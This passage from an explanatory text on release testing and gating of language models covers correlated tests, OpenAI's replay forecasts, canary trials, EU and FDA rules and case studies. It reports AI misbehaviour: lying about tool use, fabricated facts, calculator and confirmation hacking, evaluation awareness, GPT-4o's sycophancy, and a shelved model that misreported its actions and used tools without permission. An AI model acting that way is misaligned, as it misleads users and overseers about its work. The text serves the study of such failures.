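The examples so far assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor express doubt about that assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate *x* and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals *x*, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, successes and failures come in runs, and a clean test is more likely than it would be with independent trials at the same failure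 rate. If λ = 1, every trial repeats the first result, so 10,000 clean trials provide no more evidence than one.

Even a small doubt has a large effect. Take the developer who is 90% sure that the version fails at most once in 5,000 conversations, and add a 1% chance that the results are positively correlated. The worst prior gives that 1% to a version just above the ceiling whose results all repeat the first one. The developer's minimum confidence that the version meets the ceiling then changes as follows:

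| Conversations without a failure | Minimum confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% |
| 3,500 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 92% |
| 20,000 | 62% |

Confidence falls because a version that fails once in 5,000 conversations has only a 2% chance of completing 20,000 without a failure. After such a run, a serious competing explanation is that the test cannot show failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a second paper by Salako and Zhao, mentions one possible cause, a faulty checking procedure that lets failures go undetected. An AI grader with a blind spot would have the same effect.

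In the second paper's example on self-driving vehicles, confidence could eventually approach 100% after a few failures but declined after a long run without any. Isolated failures are evidence that the test results don't simply repeat one another, although each failure also means that much more testing is needed. A long run without failures doesn't lower confidence if the assessor believes that the software may have no faults, but that belief isn't credible for a language model.

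### Replaying old conversations with the new version

OpenAI's deployment simulation instead uses the users' side of the old version's record to test the candidate itself. The candidate writes the next reply in old conversations drawn at random. Williams and colleagues fix the grading instructions before they make a forecast, and they search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they apply the same graders to live conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

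The study's 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and come from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They exclude business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The 20 categories include disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and scoring rules in advance. They filed a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a revised set on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

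### How accurate the forecasts were

The study's strongest result is that replay predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Across the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12, and the existing test 7. Three of the existing test's six misses were ties, because it found no extremist content in any model. For all 27 changes, large and small, replay got 20 right and the existing test 16.

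The main registered hypothesis was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The results did not support it. The score measured how improbable the live counts were under each forecast, averaged over the 20 categories. Replay scored better in 11 categories but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66).

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the categories. Confirmation hacking means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. Calculator hacking means using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search.

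| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Common behaviours dominate the average score, and a single category, fabricated facts, kept replay from beating the assumption of no change. A registered comparison with the older prompt set favoured replay (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers do not call this confirmatory because they had corrected an error after seeing the results.

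Assuming no change amounts to borrowing the old record at full weight. This did well because most rates changed little between these two models. Replay was closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. A release gate is mainly meant to catch large changes, and replay did catch the threefold rise in lying about tools.

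Replay's errors could also be large. The median error across the three releases was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But replay underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold, and the old version's rate would have been a better guide. A developer could allow for such errors by requiring the forecast to be well below the ceiling, but with a 21-fold margin, a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would require a forecast of about 1 in 21,000 or lower.

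To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations, so any difference from its live rates had to come from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The old conversations were therefore a fairly good substitute for the new ones, at least between these models. They warn that this may not hold after a large change in what a model can do.

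### What replay can and cannot detect

In theory, replay can miss any fault that is too rare for the sample size. Williams and colleagues calculated a detection threshold for *new* kinds of misbehaviour of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 conversations contains about 20 cases. They assumed that the automated search finds any new behaviour with at least ten cases, and that at most ten new kinds exist. Under those assumptions, the chance of missing any new kind that reaches the threshold is at most 5%.

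OpenAI gives a lower floor of 1 in 200,000 messages for measuring rates in its experiments. Both floors are far below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, but neither is low enough to measure the rate of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

Little evidence supports the assumption about the search. The researchers know of one new misbehaviour that these releases introduced, the calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before release, but the behaviour was fairly common.

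Replay reduces the problem of models recognising tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for six groups of conventional tests. A model that cannot tell replays from live use would struggle to behave well only in replays.

Agent sessions are harder to replay, because each action may depend on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

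Outsiders cannot see a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues reported an average error of a factor of 2.4 with this data and 1.75 with recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for behaviours involving agents, which are mostly absent from WildChat. An auditor could therefore use public data to check a model's behaviour in ordinary chat, but not to approve a coding agent.

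### Earlier scores as a guide to which questions to ask

Old results can also guide the choice of test items without influencing the verdict. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) describes a method that uses a record of which questions earlier models answered correctly to predict the new model's chance of answering each one correctly. The method updates these predictions after every answer, and more often selects questions whose outcome is uncertain or whose answer would improve the other predictions.

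Each answer gives an estimate of the model's accuracy over all *N* questions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{z_i-\hat p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term is the average predicted chance of a correct answer. The second corrects that average using the result *z* on question *i* (1 if correct, 0 if not), the prediction for that question and the probability *q* of choosing it. Suppose earlier models suggest 90% on every question, but the new model's true accuracy is 80%. If all questions are equally likely to be chosen, the correction averages −10 points, which brings the average estimate to 80%. Misleading results from earlier models therefore make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

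In the experiments, the method needed as few as one-fifth as many questions as uniform random sampling for an interval of the same width. The developer must fix the number of questions beforehand, and the guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. An exact guarantee is much harder to obtain. With 1,200 questions, a standard inequality gave an interval of plus or minus 157 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

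*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, July 2026) adapts the idea so that the developer can check the interval after every answer and stop at any time. It builds the interval from e-processes, the running bets used in sequential testing. If the new model differs from the earlier ones, the interval is still valid but narrows more slowly.

In their tests, which used simulated models and sets of 500 questions, no method of choosing questions was best throughout. Uniform random choice often did about as well as the methods that used history. One reason is that the bets must stay small when some questions are rarely chosen, as in the labelling study by Zhou and colleagues.

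These intervals are far too wide for rare failures. Hsu and Shekhar aimed for widths between 5 and 15 percentage points, which is at least 50 times the ceiling in the running example. Both methods also measure accuracy on a fixed set of questions, which may not represent live use. A developer can still apply the same principle to a betting test by basing the stake on the old version's failure rate, because a poor stake lengthens the test without raising its 5% risk.

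### When an old test result is still valid

Software teams often skip a check entirely when nothing it depends on has changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out conditions under which this gives the same release decision as running every check again:

- The team has declared everything that can affect the check's outcome.
- The system can detect any change in those inputs, usually by comparing digital fingerprints.
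- The check always gives the same result for the same inputs, or both approaches use the same statistical rule.
- The gate itself confirms that each stored result is a pass, is recent enough, carries an authorised signature, and belongs to this candidate and its intended use.

Their gate blocked eight of nine attempts to pass off unsuitable evidence, such as results from another deployment or a fail edited into a pass. The ninth got through because a fairness check depended on the definition of the groups it compared, but nobody had listed that definition as an input. When the definition changed, the old result still looked valid.

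Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often reused results are out of date by replaying 38,083 changes in 714 public machine-learning projects that used Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a step only when a declared input changes. Reuse avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of changes, the tool reused at least one result even though code or settings behind it had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of projects. Evaluation steps were affected most, with 4.9% of their reused results out of date.

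Most of the outdated results were probably still correct. In a manual check of 40 cases, 36 had a real missing declaration, but the change had plausibly altered the result in only 14. That suggests that about 1.2% of all changes had such an effect. Direct evidence is scarce, since only three of 40 attempts to rerun the affected steps gave a usable comparison, and the output had changed in one of those three.

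One of those 14 cases came from the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, which uses a model to value homes for tax. In January 2024, its staff changed how they calculated the fairness statistics, but they had not declared the evaluation script as an input, so the tool would have kept the old figures. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes made before the staff declared their scripts that August, and in none of the 141 made afterwards.

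Listing the code that each step imports, which a program can do automatically, reduced outdated reuse from 3.3% to 0.4% of changes and still avoided 81.6% of the work. Rerunning a random 10% of reused steps and declaring each missing input this exposed reduced outdated reuse by only 22%. Such spot checks are better for revealing that declarations are incomplete than for preventing outdated reuse. If a missing declaration affects a check in all 26 releases of a year, and rerunning the check would always expose it, a 10% spot check at each release has a 93.5% chance of finding it that year.

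For a language model, the first condition severely limits reuse. New weights, a new system instruction or a shorter thinking time can change any reply, so every test of the model's behaviour depends on all three. A developer could reuse a security scan of a tool it has not changed, or a licence check on unchanged training data. If it changes only an output filter, it could also keep tests of the model without the filter, but it would need to retest the failure rate that users experience.

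## Staged release, rollback and exemptions from full testing

A developer can release a candidate to a few users first, then widen the release or withdraw it. It can also do less testing on a new version that it judges similar enough to one already assessed.

### A trial on live traffic

In a *staged release*, the developer gives the candidate version to a small random share of users while everyone else keeps the current one. Software engineers call the first stage a *canary test*. According to Lindon, most modern A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users, serve as quality gates of this kind.

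Suppose the developer in the running example handles a million conversations a day and gives the candidate 1% of them, or 10,000 trials a day. A candidate with a failure rate at the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 produces about 10 serious failures a day, and one that fails once in 5,000 conversations produces about two.

These trials come from real use, so the developer does not have to guess the mix of topics, and the model has no artificial test to recognise. A grader still has to judge the replies, and it will miss the same faults as before.

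The developer can use the betting test described earlier to decide when to widen the release. A version that fails once in 5,000 conversations needs about 6,300 trials on average to pass, which takes about 15 hours if it receives 1% of traffic. If the developer divides a 5% error budget equally among 26 versions, the average rises to 13,100 trials, or about 31 hours.

A short test before the trial limits the harm to its users. A run of 299 conversations without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. The version with a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 passes this test 94% of the time, so the test causes few false holds.

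### Netflix's test for counts of errors

The developer also needs a rule for withdrawing the candidate. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* describes a test that Netflix uses to compare error counts as they arrive. Errors become more frequent when traffic is heavy, so a rise in the count may be unrelated to the new version. The test avoids this problem by using only which version each error came from.

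Let *ρ* be a version's share of users and *e^δ* its relative error rate. The probability that the next error comes from the candidate (version 1) rather than the current version (version 0) is

$$\theta_1=\frac{\rho_1e^{\delta_1}}{\rho_0e^{\delta_0}+\rho_1e^{\delta_1}}$$

If the candidate and a comparison group each have 1% of users and the versions are equally good, each new error is equally likely to come from either group. A busy hour doesn't change this, because it multiplies both groups' error rates by the same factor.

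The test bets against that hypothesis and adjusts its bets to the counts so far. With equal groups and the default settings, the evidence after *a* errors from the candidate and *b* from the comparison group is

$$E=2^{a+b}\,\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}$$

The developer withdraws the candidate if *E* reaches 20 and the candidate has more errors. As with the earlier betting tests, an equally good version triggers an alarm at most 5% of the time.

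| Failures in the comparison group | Failures from the candidate that trigger an alarm |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 |

If the current version fails once in 5,000 conversations and the candidate once in 1,000, their groups produce about two and ten failures a day, respectively. The counts should therefore reach 3 and 16 after just over a day and a half. A candidate that fails once in 100 conversations would produce eight failures in about two hours.

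Netflix's own alarms can be much faster. In one canary test, the company counted how often a title successfully began to play. Successful starts fell so sharply with the new version that the test detected the fault in less than a second. Engineers stopped the release, which would have affected about 60% of devices. The test was that fast because playback starts are so frequent, so a developer counting ten serious failures a day cannot expect the same speed.

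The test assumes that the ratio between the two error rates stays constant and that one error does not make another more likely. A single user who retries a failing request eight times could trigger an alarm, so the developer should count at most one failure per user.

A developer will usually watch for several kinds of failure. Lindon notes that a canary test may monitor hundreds of measurements, and recommends the *e-BH* procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms even when the measurements are related. With 20 kinds of failure and a 5% limit, a single alarm requires *E* to reach 400. The candidate would need 13 failures against none to trigger it, rather than eight. If two alarms occurred together, *E* would need to reach only 200 for each.

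As with the behavioural shift test, the lack of an alarm does not show that the candidate meets the ceiling. The developer therefore needs the bet against the ceiling to decide when to widen the release and the count comparison to decide when to withdraw it.

### What users bear during the trial

Lindon and Malek acknowledge that users in a canary test still experience any fault in the new release. A small trial only reduces the number of failures.

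| Failure rate | Failures with 1% of traffic | Failures after full release |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 100 a day | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | one in 1,000 days | one in 10 days |

The last row shows why the method fails for rare, irreversible harm. The trial will almost certainly end before the model produces working instructions for a weapon, and if the model does produce them during the trial, withdrawing the version cannot undo that.

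Slow harm is difficult to detect. A chatbot that encourages emotional dependence may take months to harm someone. If the harm appears after eight weeks, a developer that ships every two weeks will have released four newer versions by then. To measure the effect, the developer would have to keep some users on the old version for months.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them from people who have downloaded them or monitor what those people do with their copies. It can run a hosted trial before publishing, but the trial gives little evidence of what happens after users remove the safeguards.

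A developer can ask for volunteers instead of assigning users at random. This is fairer to the people who bear the risk, but volunteers may use the model differently from everyone else. Releasing to selected businesses first has the same statistical drawback.

### The EU rules on similar models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. Before putting such a model on the market, the developer must identify these risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce those that are not. If parts of an earlier assessment of the same model are still appropriate, the developer need not repeat them.

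The Code also relaxes some duties for a *similarly safe or safer model*. The developer compares the new model with a reference model that already complies with the Code. For each risk, Appendix 2 sets three main conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially raise the risk.
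- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

The developer makes this judgement and must justify it in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes that developers usually have the necessary information only about their own models.

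The exemption mainly reduces outside scrutiny. The developer does not have to arrange independent evaluations of the new model or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. It must still assess the model's risks itself.

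The Code does not say how large a "negligible" margin may be. A developer may find no clear difference between two models only because the benchmark is too small to detect one. If each exempted version became the reference for the next, small increases in risk could also add up, as small losses do in a non-inferiority gate.

The Code sets no maximum failure rate either. Developers choose their own risk tiers, which must be measurable, and may express a risk estimate in words such as "moderate". They must add a safety margin for uncertainty, based partly on how accurate similar assessments have been. This margin should cover errors like OpenAI's 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking.

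### What triggers a new assessment at a company

OpenAI applies these rules through its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company updates a model's safety report after a new risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. Such grounds include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Releasing an updated model may also trigger lighter tests.

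For its most capable models, OpenAI considers every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer.

A developer that ships every two weeks would release about 13 versions between these reviews. It might have a more capable model due within a month at almost every review, so the second exception could apply each time. The next model would then need its own assessment before going on the market. But if the developer calls the next release a new version of the same model, only the rules on updates apply. The requirements can therefore depend as much on how the developer classifies a release as on the size of the change.

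OpenAI's framework gives no number for a "material" change, but the October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set two numerical limits. It required a full assessment once *effective compute*, a measure of training scale that accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold in risky areas, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. An outsider with the right data could check whether such a rule had been followed. But both limits were designed to track capability, and a small change to training can make a model less honest without making it more capable.

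OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the decision to people. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework sets performance levels in advance for some tests, but the conclusion that a model has crossed a risk threshold also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

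### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical software before the manufacturer makes them. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new application.

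The FDA's guidance of December 2024 for AI-enabled devices divides the plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from another type of scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the update will reach users.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and the combined effect of all of them.

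A new version is similar enough if the plan lists the change, the device keeps its intended use, and the version passes the agreed tests. The FDA decides which changes and tests to allow, and the manufacturer then runs the tests itself. If a change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer has to consider whether the change needs a new application.

This arrangement resembles a release gate because an outside authority agrees to the rule before anyone sees the results. It limits error only as well as the agreed tests do, and the risk of error still accumulates over a series of changes.

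An AI developer could write such a plan for narrow changes, like shortening a model's thinking time within fixed limits. A plan for "new training data" would cover almost any change. A general chatbot also has so many uses that requiring its intended use to stay the same would rule out very few changes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combined evidence and judgement in deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update generally did well on OpenAI's stored tests, and users in a small A/B test liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users by flattering them or endorsing their doubts and impulses.

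OpenAI decided that the favourable user response outweighed the testers' doubts. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

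The A/B test was a small live trial, and it supported the wrong decision. It recorded approval, preferences and patterns of use, but people may approve of a reply because it flatters them. The update's training had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training and testing relied partly on the same flawed signal. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have confirmed that users liked the update.

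OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. A rule that exempts small changes one at a time could miss such combined effects, and OpenAI itself concluded that no launch is small.

The rollback also shows the risk of releasing a version to all users at once. In the running example, a version whose failure rate is twice the ceiling would cause about 8,000 serious failures in four days of full traffic, compared with 80 in a trial on 1% of traffic. The emergency change to the instructions created another version, which OpenAI had only hours to test. A developer that expects to need rollbacks should test any emergency instructions in advance and keep the previous version ready to run.

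OpenAI said that, at the time, it used its evaluations of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. After the rollback, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

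The decisive evidence came from tests before release and outweighed the gain in capability. Jain's reported explanation suggests both a relative and a fixed requirement. The comparison with the predecessor is relative. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which implies a fixed standard. The reported explanation includes no failure rates, numbers of trials or margins, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model missed a limit set in advance or staff judged the overall results unacceptable.

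OpenAI released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, even though it had also raised a serious safety concern. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses received access first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore added safeguards and staged the release when a model reached a published threshold, but held a model back when its honesty and restraint declined. This may be because a developer can restrict who uses a dangerous capability, but a model that misreports its own actions could mislead any user.

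A hold does not remove every risk, because staff may still use the model internally. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents. A developer that lets its staff use a held candidate has in effect released it to them, and needs a separate requirement for internal use.

### Judgement and fixed rules

The GPT-4o case is a good argument for judgement. The expert testers noticed a fault that no formal test measured, and a gate based only on formal results would have passed the update. People can also recognise when a test is unreliable, for example because its grader has stopped working. OpenAI cites the robustness of test methods as one reason to weigh all the evidence together.

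But judgement also caused the mistake, since OpenAI's decision-makers heard the testers' doubts and released the model anyway. Nobody can calculate how often the testers are right without a record of their other verdicts. The more often they feel that good versions are slightly off, the less weight their warning deserves.

A few release decisions are not enough to estimate how often such decisions are wrong. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025. If one of those releases was a mistake and the decisions were independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 66%. Even with no mistakes in 26 decisions, the bound would be almost 11%.

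The record also lacks evidence on whether held versions should have been released. Complaints and incidents may expose a bad release, but users never test a version that the developer holds back. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Stated thresholds can still leave room for judgement. The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* sends builds that narrowly miss its thresholds to engineers. In 38 test runs, it rejected two builds, and a later analysis traced both rejections to one measure, the share of answers that cited evidence when they should have. The thresholds would be far too loose for the running example, since the gate allows up to 5% of its safety tests to fail.

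A developer can also let experts hold a candidate that has passed the statistical gate, but not release one that has failed it. Vetoes cannot raise the probability of a false release, so the gate's 5% limit still applies, but they make false holds more likely. If the gate passes a good version 96% of the time and the experts wrongly veto one good version in five, independently of the gate, a good version's chance of release falls to 77%.

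To learn whether the vetoes are worth their drawbacks, the developer should have each expert record a verdict and reasons before seeing the test results. It can later compare the verdicts on released versions with what happened in use. For held versions, it can ask a second group of experts to review the same evidence without knowing the first group's verdict. Frequent disagreement would show that the decision depends heavily on who makes it. Agreement would not prove the hold correct, because both groups may make the same mistake.
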